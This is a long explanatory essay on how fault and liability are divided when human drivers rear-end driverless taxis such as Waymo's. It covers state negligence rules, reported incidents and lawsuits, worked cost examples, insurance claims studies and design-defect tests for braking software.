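Both states' rules depend on foreseeability. In Florida, the test is whether the following driver should have anticipated a stop at that time and place. In New York, drivers must anticipate stops that are foreseeable in the prevailing traffic, even sudden and frequent ones. Judges developed these tests for human drivers, whose reasons for braking are usually visible to the driver behind.

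*Technological Opacity, Predictability, and Self-Driving Cars* (2016), by law professor Harry Surden and robotics researcher Mary-Anne Williams, examines what happens when that familiarity is missing. Surden and Williams argue that people avoid a great deal of harm by predicting one another's movements, which they do by imagining what they would think and do in the other person's place. This ability, which psychologists call theory of mind, works badly on a machine that perceives the road differently, so self-driving cars may be harder for ordinary people to predict than human drivers. Surden and Williams were interested in how the law might encourage more predictable machines, but their argument also bears on who should pay after a crash, because a driver who could not have predicted a stop has a stronger rebuttal to the presumption.

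An operator can reply that drivers learn to adjust, since Waymos are easy to recognise and a careful driver might leave extra room behind one, as they would behind a bus. This argument has some force, but it is risky for the company, because if everyone knows that its cars brake without visible cause, a claimant will ask why the company has not fixed them.

A car's reputation is also an unreliable guide to how it will drive, because its operator can change its behavior. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) described cars once known for extreme caution making illegal U-turns and accelerating hard the moment a light turned green. By then, a San Francisco driver who had learned to expect a slow start from a Waymo would have been wrong. It seems more sensible to ask whether the driver behind could see the reason for a particular stop than whether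 that driver knew how the current software behaves.

### Stops that preceded crashes

No court seems to have applied either state's rule to a driverless car. The incidents below happened in California and Arizona, so *Birge* and *Tutrani* suggest how a judge there might reason but would not be binding.

On a rainy Saturday morning in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101, just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. It passed a stop sign at the end of the on-ramp, went about 30 metres along the right-hand lane and stopped where there was no shoulder. According to Waymo's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, filed under the Standing General Order, it stayed there for two minutes and 18 seconds while two buses and two cars joined the freeway and went round it. Then an SUV moved left to do the same and struck a pickup truck in the next lane. The pickup went through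 the barrier at the edge of the bridge and fell more than 15 feet to the road below. Two of its passengers complained of back pain.

The presumption does not apply here because nobody was hit from behind. The pickup's passengers would have to prove negligence against the SUV driver, Waymo or both. The lack of contact would not protect Waymo if a court followed *Tutrani*. Waymo's better argument is that the SUV driver had more time to react. The officer in *Tutrani* slowed seconds before the crash, whereas four vehicles had already passed the Waymo safely, and the SUV driver could see a stationary car ahead and should have checked the next lane. But someone pulling away from a stop sign with 30 metres of clear road cannot reach freeway speed before having to merge. It was foreseeable that a driver would eventually misjudge the gap, and a jury could reasonably blame both parties.

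Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar whom Understanding AI consulted, suggested judging where a driverless car stops by asking either whether the stop was lawful or whether a taxi would stop there. The US 101 stop fails both tests. Drivers may not stop on a freeway without good cause, and a cab driver who had strayed onto one would have driven on to the next exit. Waymo would also have to explain why its car could not do the same, since the car drove off along US 101 in autonomous mode after the collision.

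**Waiting to change lanes.** Another Waymo report from the same month describes a milder version, on a state highway in San Francisco at about 8:15 p.m. The car stopped in its lane with its left signal on, waiting to move into a turn lane. A car and an SUV stopped behind it, and then a second SUV hit the first one. In November, Waymo received notice of an allegation that its car had contributed to the crash. Human drivers stop like this near junctions every day, and two vehicles had already stopped behind the Waymo. Unless it braked harder than its report suggests, the last driver should have foreseen a queue.

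In December 2025, a dog ran into a Phoenix road from the south curb in front of a Waymo. The Waymo slowed and began moving into the right-hand lane, and the car behind hit it. Waymo reported that its car was going 9 miles per hour and that the crash caused a minor injury that needed hospital treatment. Understanding AI suggested that the Waymo may have braked suddenly enough to surprise the other driver. Even so, the following driver has a weak case, because most people would brake for a dog, and drivers should leave enough room for the car ahead to stop when an animal runs into a city street. The case would be stronger if the dog had been hidden from the following driver, or if the Waymo had braked much harder than it needed to.

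Drivers have to give way to emergency vehicles, so software that stops for one is doing what the law requires. In Scottsdale in November 2023, a Waymo braked just past a crosswalk to keep an intersection clear for an approaching emergency vehicle, according to Waymo's account, and a car hit it from behind. In another incident, according to Waymo's crash report, an emergency vehicle with its lights on had just crossed in front of a Waymo at a red light. When the light turned green, the Waymo moved forward, stopped briefly because it had detected a siren, and had begun to move again when the car behind hit it. In both cases the driver behind had some chance of seeing or hearing the emergency vehicle, and the driver at the light had presumably just watched it go by.

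The harder case is a stop that Waymo attributed to a "potential nearby emergency vehicle", which Understanding AI thinks may not have existed. If there was no siren or flashing light, the driver behind could react only to the Waymo's brake lights. To that driver, the stop would look just like the one alleged against Birge. Under Florida's rule the case would probably reach a jury, and under New York's the stop could reduce what the driver owes. Unneeded braking can also be hard enough to injure people without a collision. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* reports workplace-safety filings in which a contractor that employs Waymo's test drivers recorded 11 injuries in 2025, mostly from aggressive braking. One driver in Phoenix missed more than 150 days of work after an unexplained braking event.

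The following driver has difficulty proving their case. They can testify that they heard no siren, but only the company knows what its microphones and cameras picked up. In another crash that Understanding AI found, a Waymo started to move, stopped again and put on its hazard lights before a vehicle hit it from behind. The company's report gave no reason for the car's behavior.

According to Waymo's report, one of its cars stopped at a San Mateo intersection where the signals had failed in October 2025, and another car ran into the back of it. California drivers must normally treat a dead signal as a stop sign, so the following driver should have been ready to stop too. Two months later, a power cut darkened signals across much of San Francisco. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, reported that cars halted mid-ride, some in the middle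 of the street with hazard lights flashing. Other drivers can be expected to foresee a pause at a dark intersection, but a car that stays stopped is a different hazard, closer to the US 101 stop, and a taxi driver would have moved on.

At least one Waymo in San Francisco was standing in a no-stopping zone when another vehicle hit it. Smith's two tests can give different answers in such a case, because cabs often stop where they should not. Many states treat a breach of a traffic rule as evidence of negligence, and some treat it as negligence in itself, but the breach must also have contributed to the crash. A car standing at the curb is easier to foresee than one that brakes without warning. The driver who hit it would have to explain why they failed to see it, and the no-stopping sign would not help them much unless the car was obstructing a lane or the view.

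### Lawsuits over sudden moves

No driver who rear-ended a driverless car appears to have pursued a claim over its sudden stop to judgment. The publicly known suits concern slightly different manoeuvres, and none has produced a ruling on what other road users should expect of driving software.

The earliest case is *Nilsson v. General Motors*. In December 2017, Oscar Nilsson was riding a motorcycle in San Francisco behind a Chevrolet Bolt that GM's Cruise unit was testing with a human driver on board. According to a statement from Nilsson's lawyers, *Lemberg Law Sues General Motors for Injuries from a Self-Driving Car* (Lemberg, 2018), the driver told the car to change lanes to the left. Nilsson rode forward into the space it had left. He alleged in his complaint that the car then "suddenly veered back" and knocked him down. GM told California regulators that the car had begun to merge into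 a gap in heavy traffic and then abandoned the manoeuvre.

Nilsson sued for negligence in January 2018, claiming more than $75,000 for injuries to his neck and shoulder. GM's report to the state cited a traffic report that put him at fault for passing on the right, according to Popular Science's *A motorcyclist is suing GM after crashing into its self-driving car*. His best reply would have been that a rider who sees a car leave a lane does not expect it to come straight back. But human drivers often abandon lane changes, and a cautious rider waits until the car has finished. GM had agreed to settle by the start of June 2018 (Insurance Journal, 2018), so no court decided between these arguments. GM said both sides wanted to resolve the case, according to the BBC's *GM settles self-driving legal action with California biker*.

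Jenifer Hanki's case against Waymo depends on where the car stopped. She was riding in a San Francisco bike lane in February 2025 when a passenger getting out of a Waymo opened a rear door into her path. Her complaint, published by Bay Area Bicycle Law (2025), alleges that the car had stopped beside a no-stopping sign to let out four passengers and that a second Waymo was also involved. Futurism reported her allegations that she suffered brain and spine injuries and that the system meant to warn passengers before they open a door had failed. No settlement or judgment has come to light.

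Whether the stop was lawful may matter less in her case than it first appears. The sign let commercial vehicles with six wheels stand there for 30 minutes, so a delivery truck could lawfully have stopped in the same place and opened its door into the same lane. The claim looks stronger if it rests on what a careful taxi driver would have done, which is to check the mirror and tell the passengers to wait. The complaint's allegation about the warning system addresses this point.

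Waymo has also sued a driver who hit one of its cars. In 2024, according to The Independent, it alleged that Konstantine Nikka-Sher Piterman drove his Tesla through a stop sign and accelerated in order to hit the back of a Waymo. Piterman blamed the Waymo. The company asked for $45,795 in compensation and $137,000 in punitive damages, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo Is Suing 2 Alleged Vandals For Over $270,000 In Damages*. Only a deliberate collision would justify the punitive damages, but a driver who had merely been following too closely could owe similar compensation for the company's losses.

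## How percentages of fault become money

When a driver runs into the back of a taxi, both the driver and the company that owns the taxi usually have losses, so one crash can produce two claims. The driver claims against the company for an injury, and the company claims against the driver for the damage, as Waymo did against Piterman. Courts apply the fault rule to each claim separately. Each party bears its own loss, minus whatever it recovers, plus whatever it has to pay the other side.

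Suppose a driverless taxi brakes unnecessarily and the car behind hits it. The driver behind loses $100,000 in medical bills, wages, pain and car repairs. The company loses $30,000, mostly on sensors and bodywork. A jury assigns 60% of the fault to the driver for following too closely and 40% to the company for the braking. Their combined loss is $130,000 under any fault rule, and the rule affects only how they split it.

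### One crash under each rule

Let *D* be the driver's loss, *T* the taxi company's loss and *f* the driver's share of the fault, here 0.6. The company's share is 1 − *f*.

If the driver has no evidence to rebut the rear-driver presumption, the court treats the driver as wholly at fault and the 60/40 split does not apply. The driver recovers nothing and pays for the taxi as well, for a total cost of *D* + *T*.

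Under pure comparative negligence, the driver recovers 40% of $100,000, which is $40,000, and pays 60% of $30,000, which is $18,000. The driver's final cost is *D* − (1 − *f*)*D* + *fT*, which simplifies to *f*(*D* + *T*), so each side bears its own percentage of the combined loss.

Under modified comparative negligence, the driver is over the threshold and recovers nothing, but the company is under it and still collects its $18,000. The driver's cost is *D* + *fT*. Under contributory negligence, each side bears its own loss because both were at fault.

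| Rule | Driver's cost, if mostly at fault | Driver bears | Company bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption stands unrebutted | *D* + *T* | $130,000 | $0 |
| Pure comparative negligence | *f*(*D* + *T*) | $78,000 | $52,000 |
| Modified, 50% or 51% bar | *D* + *fT* | $118,000 | $12,000 |
| Contributory negligence | *D* | $100,000 | $30,000 |

Despite its reputation as the harshest rule, contributory negligence costs this driver $18,000 less than the modern bar does, because it blocks both claims, while the bar blocks only the claim of the party with more of the fault. Contributory negligence is much worse for a driver who is only slightly to blame. With 10% of the fault, the driver would bear $100,000 under it, compared with $13,000 under the pure rule and $10,000 under the bar, which would block the company's claim.

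These are costs before insurance. The driver's liability policy would pay the company's $18,000, up to the policy limit. It would pay nothing towards the driver's own $100,000, which would fall on health insurance, any collision cover and the driver's savings. So the driver's liability insurance would not replace the $40,000 that the driver loses by being over the threshold.

### The jump at the threshold

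Near an even split, a single percentage point can matter more than all the others put together.

| Driver's share of fault | Pure rule | 51% bar | 50% bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | $63,700 | $49,000 | $49,000 |
| 50% | $65,000 | $65,000 | $100,000 |
| 51% | $66,300 | $115,300 | $115,300 |

Under the pure rule, each extra point of fault costs the driver $1,300. Under a 51% bar, moving from 50% to 51% raises the driver's cost from $65,000 to $115,300. Only $300 of that $50,300 increase comes from paying a larger share of the taxi's repairs, and the rest comes from losing the driver's own claim. The driver's cost also jumps, by a smaller amount, between 49% and 50%, because the company's share of fault falls below 51% and it can collect half of its loss. Under a 50% bar, neither side can recover anything after an even split, as under contributory negligence.

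The size of each jump depends on how much the party has lost. If the driver had lost $1 million, going from 50% to 51% of the fault would cost them about $500,000. If the company had lost only $30,000 of equipment, the same change would cost it $15,000. The threshold is therefore a far bigger risk for someone with a serious injury than for a company with a damaged car, particularly if the taxi was empty.

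A 51% bar also lowers the value of claims that never reach a jury. Suppose a driver has $100,000 in damages and an adjuster thinks a jury is equally likely to put the driver's fault at 45% or 55%. Under the pure rule, the claim is worth either $55,000 or $45,000, an average of $50,000. Under a 51% bar, it is worth either $55,000 or nothing, an average of $27,500. The driver may settle for about half as much under the bar, even if a jury would have put their fault at 45% and the bar would not have applied. Jurors who know about the threshold may also choose their percentages with it in mind.

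### Which states use which rule

Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's chart gives the following position as of June 2026.

| Rule | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| Pure comparative negligence | Alaska, Arizona, California, Kentucky, Mississippi, Missouri, New Mexico, New York (except injury suits over motor accidents), Rhode Island, Washington |
| Modified, 50% bar | Arkansas, Colorado, Georgia, Idaho, Kansas, Maine, Nebraska, North Dakota, Tennessee, Utah |
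| Modified, 51% bar | Connecticut, Delaware, Florida, Hawaii, Illinois, Indiana, Iowa, Louisiana, Massachusetts, Michigan, Minnesota, Montana, Nevada, New Hampshire, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Oregon, Pennsylvania, South Carolina, Texas, Vermont, West Virginia, Wisconsin, Wyoming |
| Contributory negligence | Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia, District of Columbia |
| Slight negligence only | South Dakota |

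Robotaxi fleets are expanding into places that bar drivers from recovering damages if their share of the fault is too high. Waymo built up most of its early mileage in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, which are all in states with pure comparative fault. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) lists newer markets where Waymo has reported crashes with its software driving: Atlanta, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Nashville, Orlando, Philadelphia, San Antonio and Washington, D.C. In all of them, a driver who is mostly to blame for hitting a taxi recovers nothing, and in Washington, a driver with even 1% of the fault recovers nothing.

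The table also omits some differences that would change the outcome of the sample crash. New York's exception covers only suits for personal injury under Article 51, the state's no-fault insurance law. Claims for damaged property keep the pure rule, according to the New York State Senate's text of the statute, *Damages recoverable when contributory negligence or assumption of risk is established*. As written, this favours fleets, because the driver's injury claim is subject to the bar but the company's claim for its sensors is not. If the jury had reversed the percentages and put 60% of the fault on the company, the company would recover nothing in Texas and the driver would bear $40,000. In New York the company could still collect 40% of its repair bill, or $12,000, and the driver would bear $52,000.

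When there are several defendants, the result depends on whether a state compares the driver's fault with their combined fault or with each defendant's share. Suppose the driver has 40% of the fault, the fleet operator 30% and a separate company that wrote the software 30%. Nevada and Hawaii use the defendants' combined fault, so the driver recovers 60% of the loss. Minnesota compares the driver with each defendant in turn, and since 40% is more than 30%, the driver recovers nothing from either. In a state like Minnesota, dividing the work of a fleet among several companies could protect all of them. New York's new text, as reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. Civil Practice Law & Rules Section 1411*, mentions both comparisons, joined by "or", so lawyers could dispute which one applies.

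Michigan's threshold removes only compensation for non-economic harm such as pain. If $60,000 of the driver's loss were bills and lost wages, the fault rule alone would still allow the driver 40% of that, or $24,000. Indiana keeps contributory negligence for claims against public bodies, so a city running a driverless shuttle there would have a defence that a private taxi company would not. Florida's 2023 bar does not cover medical negligence, so a patient who was mostly to blame for a bad outcome, perhaps for ignoring a warning from diagnostic software, can still recover something from a careless doctor. Some states do not apply their fault percentages to product liability cases, so the same driver might recover more by suing over a defect than over negligence.

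States that change their fault rule have to decide which crashes the new one covers. Louisiana goes by the date of the accident. According to the legislature's record of *HB431* (2025), the governor signed the bill in May 2025, to take effect on January 1, 2026. The Louisiana Legislature's text also requires the judge to tell the jury what the threshold does. New York goes by the date of the lawsuit, so two people hurt in the same 2025 crash could come under different rules if one sued in April 2026 and the other in June. MGC Law, a law firm, gives the New York rule's starting date as May 27, but Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer gives May 26. In Missouri, a comparative-fault bill went to committee in March 2026, and BillTrack50's *MO HB2714* (2026) lists no progress since.

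### From one crash to a fleet

In the sample crash, a jury looked at the braking. Most claims end before that, when an adjuster applies the rule of thumb that the driver behind pays. Suppose the driver behind always pays and every two-vehicle rear-end crash costs $10,000. The crash rates in the study by Teoh and colleagues then give the following costs.

| Per million miles | Average human driver | Waymo | Change |
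|---|---|---|---|
| It hits someone, and its side pays | $4,300 | $400 | −91% |
| Someone hits it, and they pay | $4,300 | $2,600 | −40% |
| Total | $8,600 | $3,000 | −65% |
| Other road users' share of the total | 50% | 87% | |

If a Waymo replaces an average human driver for a million miles, the people around it pay $1,700 (40%) less for rear-end crashes. Their share of the total rises from half to 87%, because the total falls by a larger percentage than the amount they pay. A company can cite the 40% drop to show that its cars are good for other drivers, and a critic can cite the 87% share.

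Before the switch, human drivers as a group paid the whole $8,600 because every crash was between two human drivers. Afterwards they pay $2,600, which is 70% less, and their share of the much smaller total falls to 87%. The person the software replaced gets most of the saving because they no longer pay for running into people, while the driver behind gets the 40%.

Someone deciding whether to welcome the taxis on their street should care about the cost per mile, because the share doesn't measure how often they will have to pay. The share matters more to someone asking who is likely to pay after a crash, or who gains from the presumption. If courts started dividing fault in these crashes, almost all of the money that shifted as a result would go from fleets to other drivers.

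These calculations assume that each taxi mile replaces one human mile. Teoh and colleagues warn that extra traffic from driverless taxis could reduce or reverse the benefit to the public. On these figures, the other drivers save nothing if taxis drive about 1.65 miles, including empty miles, for each human mile they replace.

### How far small counts weaken the sum

The Waymo column is based on only 15 crashes, and the Waymo was hit in 13 of them. The confidence interval around the 40% fall is so wide that other road users' cost could be anywhere from about $1,500 to $4,400 per million miles, and the top of that range is slightly more than they pay when a person is driving.

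More recent data point towards the top of the range, since the estimate from Waymo's injury crashes to June 2026 implies a fall of about 7% rather than 40%.

The evidence that the share rose is much stronger. With 13 crashes out of 15, a standard 95% interval for other drivers' share runs from about 60% to 98%. Jang's striking ratio for driverless cars, which uses several operators and more crashes, implies a share of 89%, with a range of 81% to 95%. So there is strong evidence that other drivers pay for most rear-end crashes involving these cars, but weak evidence on how much less they pay per mile.

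The assumption that every crash costs the same is also doubtful. A driverless taxi carries expensive sensors in exposed places, and Teoh and colleagues deliberately ignored damage to them when judging how serious a crash was. They left out 209 of the 262 front-to-rear incidents in their full sample as too minor. Some of those bumps would have cost little on an ordinary car but could have broken a sensor, which the driver behind would normally have to pay for. If hitting a Waymo costs 1.65 times as much as hitting an ordinary car, the 40% saving disappears. However, a crash costs less when the taxi is empty, because there is nobody inside to compensate for an injury.

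The driver behind is not always the one most to blame, either. Teoh and colleagues counted 53 front-to-rear crashes across all operators, including crashes of cars with a supervising driver. They coded the automated vehicle as the striking one in three and as the likely or possible main contributor in seven. So in four to seven of the other 50 crashes, or 8% to 14%, they thought the software might have been mainly responsible even though the other vehicle hit its car. If operators paid for that proportion of the crashes in which another vehicle hits a Waymo, other drivers' share would drop from 87% to between 75% and 80%. It would drop further if juries also assigned the software smaller percentages of fault in many of the rest.

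### What insurance claims count

Claims records may be a better guide to cost than crash reports, because insurers record what they pay. Waymo and Swiss Re, which sells insurance to insurers, have published two studies of third-party liability claims, made by people who say the policyholder harmed them. The first covered 3.8 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Phoenix. Waymo (2023) reported no injury claims, and Carrier Management (2023) reported a 76% reduction in property-damage claims relative to human drivers. The human baseline came from more than 600,000 claims over 125 billion miles, which the researchers adjusted to match the ZIP codes where Waymo drove.

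The second study, *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, by Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, covered 25.3 million miles in four cities. Waymo had nine property-damage claims and two injury claims, 88% and 92% fewer than human drivers would have had. Waymo (2024) put the reductions at 86% and 90% compared with newer cars that have features such as automatic emergency braking.

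Those percentages imply that human drivers would have had about 75 property claims and 25 injury claims. Counts as low as nine and two can vary a lot by chance, so the real reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 77% to 95% for property claims and from 71% to 99% for injury claims. Even the low end of each range is a large reduction. Injury claims can take years to appear, so the count of two may grow.

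Unlike a crash study, a claims study counts only the claims insurers pay after applying the fault rules. When another driver runs into a Waymo, that driver's insurer normally pays, and the crash never appears in the record of claims against Waymo. If the driver behind claims for an injury, Waymo's insurer will usually refuse because of the rear-driver presumption. A claims study limited to the 15 rear-end crashes above would thus find a reduction of about 91%, and would miss the crashes in which other drivers' costs fell by 40% or less. A low count of paid claims reflects both that Waymo crashes less and that adjusters blame it for fewer of the crashes it has.

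We can roughly estimate how much each contributes. Waymo's crash rate was 32% of the human rate in Teoh and colleagues' study, and its property claim rate was 12% of the human rate. Dividing the second by the first suggests that a crash was about 38% as likely to produce a property claim against Waymo as against a human driver. If human drivers are liable in about half of their crashes, Waymo is liable in about a fifth. Teoh and colleagues' reviewers, who read the crash reports without knowing what any insurer paid, judged that Waymo was or might have been the main contributor in 10 of its 64 driverless crashes, or 16%. The two studies cover somewhat different miles and crashes, so the agreement may be partly luck, but it suggests that adjusters' decisions about Waymo roughly match what happened on the road.

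The local fault rule also changes the number of claims. In the sample crash, the driver has a $40,000 claim against the company in Phoenix and none in Austin, although the taxi braked the same way. Comparing Waymo with human drivers in the same ZIP codes removes some of this effect, because the same bar applies to claims against human drivers, but it can't remove all of it. The bar blocks claims by people who are mostly to blame, and they probably make up a larger share of those who crash into Waymos than of those who crash into human drivers. As fleets move into Texas, Florida and Georgia, their advantage in claims should therefore grow even if their software stays the same.

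No newer claims study seems to have appeared. Waymo's crash figures now cover 271 million miles (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*), but the claims data cover less than a tenth of that distance. Jang's pricing paper, from June 2026, still opens with the nine and two claims.

That paper also shows how little an insurer can conclude from one city's record. Insurers combine a city's own crash rate with the average across cities, giving the city's rate a weight between 0 and 1, called its credibility. Using 648 reported Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles, Jang calculated weights of 0.46 for Phoenix and 0.12 for Austin. Phoenix had 2.90 crashes per million miles and the four cities together had 5.59, so the blended estimate for Phoenix is 4.37. Even after about 47 million miles there, more than half of the estimate comes from the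 four-city average. For Miami, where the model had no usable local data, the prediction ranged from 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles, too wide a range to set a price from.

*IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that, according to the insurance trade association NAMIC, its members need credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs, before they can price automated miles differently from human-driven ones. To work out the cost to everyone else, they would also need data on the claims that fleets and their passengers make against the drivers who hit them. Neither Swiss Re study counts those claims.

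## Proving that the software drove badly

A driver who runs into the back of a taxi and loses $100,000 can recover $40,000 only if a jury puts 40% of the fault on the taxi company. To get that finding, the driver must prove either that the company was negligent or that its software was defective. Either way, the driver must explain what the car should have done instead, and the company has most of the evidence.

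### Who the driver is

In a claim between two motorists, it is clear who was driving. A driverless taxi is controlled only by software, and a federal appeals judge remarked in 1984 that "robots cannot be sued". According to Casey's *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (2019), many states have changed their laws so that a vehicle's operator need not be a person. But a rule about who gets the traffic ticket doesn't settle who pays for an injury.

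Texas statutes, bills and police guidance have defined the operator of a self-driving vehicle in different ways. Under the state's earlier statute, as reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 545.453. Operator of Automated Motor Vehicle* (2019), the owner of the driving system counted as the operator "solely" for judging compliance with traffic law, which left liability for injuries open. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, in effect since September 2025, makes the driving system itself, a program with no assets, the operator whenever it is engaged. Any citation goes to the vehicle's owner or, for an authorized service, to the company that holds the authorization. Another bill from the same year, the Texas Legislature's *Texas House Bill HB5117* (2025), would have made the system's manufacturer the operator for deciding liability after a collision, so claimants would have known whom to sue.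 TxDMV's *SB 2807 LE Handout*, which the state's motor vehicle department gives to police, defines the operator as whoever causes the system to engage.

Claimants can get round this by suing a company for its own carelessness. Soh (2021), in *Towards a Control-Centric Account of Tort Liability for Automated Vehicles*, argues that courts have always tied liability for road accidents to control, and that control in law means influence over a risk. An employer controls an employee without dictating every movement. By the same reasoning, a developer that sets how readily a car brakes controls part of the risk of a rear-end crash, and so does an operator that chooses where the car runs. Soh writes mainly about Australia, where the National Transport Commission similarly treats the company that certifies a driving system as in control while the system is engaged.

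If a court treats the software as a driver whose mistakes the company is liable for, one bad stop may be enough to prove the claim. If the company is liable only for its own conduct, the claimant must show that it designed, tested or deployed the car carelessly, which one bad stop may not prove. Oscar Nilsson's complaint against General Motors accused the car itself of driving negligently, but the case settled before any court ruled on whether a car can do so.

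### A careful human, a careful machine or a good record

The most familiar standard is the reasonable human driver. *Mind the Gaps* (2025), a paper on expressing traffic rules in a form that software can follow, argues that courts should compare an automated car with a human doing the same task, because people may reasonably expect the car to be as safe. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) summarises a similar test proposed by the engineer Philip Koopman, under which the company would escape liability if the car reduced risk as well as an attentive, unimpaired driver would have. Chen and Shladover could not see how anyone would carry out that evaluation in practice. But juries make this judgment about human drivers every day, and a sudden stop on an open road is not much harder to judge because software made it.

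Judging software by the standard of a human driver can be too lenient. In 2018 one of Uber's automated test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona at night. Uber released dashcam footage in which she seemed to step out of the shadows, and the local police chief concluded that no human could have reacted in time. But the car also had radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and both work in the dark. Investigators later blamed Uber's software. Casey cites the crash as a warning against judging a machine by the limits of human eyesight.

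In *Automated Driving and Product Liability*, Smith (2017) expects claimants to compare an automated system with both a human driver and a comparable automated system. On his account, the system has performed unreasonably if either would have done better in the same circumstances. This test is stricter than the standard for people, since a company could lose even where its car drove as well as any person could.

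A company would rather rely on its fleet's record. If its cars have 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, it can argue that a court should not call them careless. Smith answers that the injuries a system has prevented elsewhere are generally irrelevant to whether it caused this one. A motorist with thirty clean years still has to pay for a crash caused by running a red light. A claimant also cannot check a company's record without the company's own mileage figures. Some scholars would still protect makers from liability once their cars passed a safety threshold. Casey thinks such a safe harbour would distort incentives about as badly as making the companies pay for everything.

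When a driverless taxi brakes for a plastic bag, the claimant has a good case under the human standard, because most drivers would recognise the bag and at most slow down slightly. Under a machine standard, the result depends on whether other driving software could have told the bag from a child. A jury that looked only at the fleet's average safety record would probably find for the company.

### Two tests for a defective design

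A product claim can fail before a court considers how the software drove. Smith notes that courts may not treat driving software as a product, and a company that runs its own taxis has not sold the car to anyone. If the claim survives, it will most likely concern the design, which courts judge using two tests.

Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than a reasonable consumer would expect. Smith thinks this test suits driving software, because people will expect it to drive at least as well as they do. Marchant and Lindor reported in 2012 that the test was losing favour in many states, particularly where the evidence is technical. The test is also awkward to apply to the driver behind, who never chose the taxi. A jury would have to decide what other road users may expect of the taxi, much as it would when deciding whether a stop was foreseeable.

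The risk-utility test is more common. The claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. A better hardware design usually adds to the price of each car. Smith points out that changing a few lines of code could cost almost nothing, which seems to make the claimant's task easy.

A claimant could point to a better design and still fail to prove that it would have prevented the crash. In February 2016, one of Google's test cars collided with a public bus while merging back into its lane. The software had predicted that the bus would give way, and the test driver had expected the same and did not intervene. Google then changed the software to treat large vehicles as less likely to give way. In Smith's reading, the new version was less likely to attempt the same manoeuvre but might still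 do so. Federal rules of evidence also generally stop claimants from using a later fix to prove that the earlier design was defective.

### A braking threshold worked through

Changing a few lines of code can also cause new crashes. Suppose the software estimates the probability that an object ahead is a person, and brakes hard once that probability passes a threshold. A low threshold makes the car brake early and often. Pedestrians are safer, but the car makes more unneeded stops, so more drivers rear-end it. A high threshold has the opposite effect. The following figures are invented. They assume that the fleet drives 100 million miles, and that each pedestrian crash costs $1 million and each rear-end crash $50,000.

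| Setting | Pedestrian crashes | Rear-end crashes from unneeded braking | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes early | 2 | 80 | $6.0 million |
| Middle | 3 | 30 | $4.5 million |
| Brakes late | 8 | 10 | $8.5 million |

If the company chose the early setting, a driver who hit one of its cars has a good argument that the software drove badly. The middle setting would have avoided 50 rear-end crashes, saving $2.5 million, but added one pedestrian crash costing $1 million. If the company chose the middle setting, the same argument fails, because braking late would save $1 million in rear-end crashes but add $5 million in pedestrian crashes. An injured pedestrian could not fault the middle setting either, because braking early costs more overall.

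The driver must also prove causation. Of the 80 rear-end crashes at the early setting, 50 would not have happened at the middle setting, so there is a 62.5% chance that the middle setting would have prevented any given crash. That is more likely than not, but courts are often reluctant to decide a case on a percentage alone. The company could settle the question by replaying the car's sensor data at the middle setting.

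A better design could vary the threshold with the risk of a collision from behind. Let *p* be the chance that the object is a person, *L* the cost of hitting one, *q* the chance that hard braking causes a collision from behind, and *R* the cost of that collision. If braking would save the person, it is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than *qR*. With the costs above and a car so close behind that *q* is 10%, the software should brake for anything with more than a 0.5% chance of being a person. With nobody behind, *q* is zero, so any chance that the object is a person justifies braking.

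A driver who argues only that the taxi braked for an uncertain hazard has a weak case, because even a small chance of hitting a person outweighs a likely bumper repair. The driver would do better to argue that competent software would have recognised a bag and put the chance of a person close to zero, that softer braking would have been enough, or that the designers could have used the rear sensors to allow for the gap to the car behind. Each argument requires evidence about what the sensors detected and how other software could have interpreted it.

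Juries may not do this calculation calmly. Smith suggests that they may sympathise with a claimant who says the developer should have given safety more weight, and that outrage at the values in the code could lead to punitive damages. That would help an injured pedestrian more than the driver behind, who has the less appealing argument that the software braked too readily to avoid hitting people. Because each trial concerns one crash, a company could lose to a pedestrian for braking too late and to a motorist for braking too early, even if its setting was the best available.

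### Inferring fault from the crash itself

Casey argues that claimants seldom need to look inside the software. Courts have long allowed juries to infer negligence from the circumstances of an accident, under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing itself speaks". It comes from *Byrne v. Boadle*, an 1863 English case in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a pedestrian. The pedestrian could not show what had gone wrong inside, and the court accepted the fall itself as evidence of negligence. Casey compares driving software to the warehouse. A jury doesn't need to know which line of code failed if the car's recordings show that it did something a sound system would not.

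His main precedent is the litigation over Toyota cars that drivers said had accelerated on their own. In one federal case, Toyota asked the judge to end the claim because nobody had identified a precise defect in the software. The judge refused because a jury could infer from the driver's testimony and other evidence that the car had kept accelerating while she braked. An Oklahoma jury awarded $3 million in another of the cases, and Toyota moved to settle hundreds more. In the federal case, though, much of the evidence for that inference came from experts, so the claimant still faced the expense of expert evidence even without having to find the faulty line of code.

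Casey also counts 86 crashes in California between 2014 and September 2018 in which the software was in control. None led to a trial, and the software was at fault in two. He concludes that the car's recordings make blame easier to assign. The lack of trials is weaker evidence than he suggests, because small claims settle whether or not the blame is clear, and an injured person who cannot afford to dispute the company's version may accept it. He responds more convincingly to those who find robots too complicated for negligence law, arguing that nobody understands exactly how a human brain drives either, and courts judge drivers by what they did.

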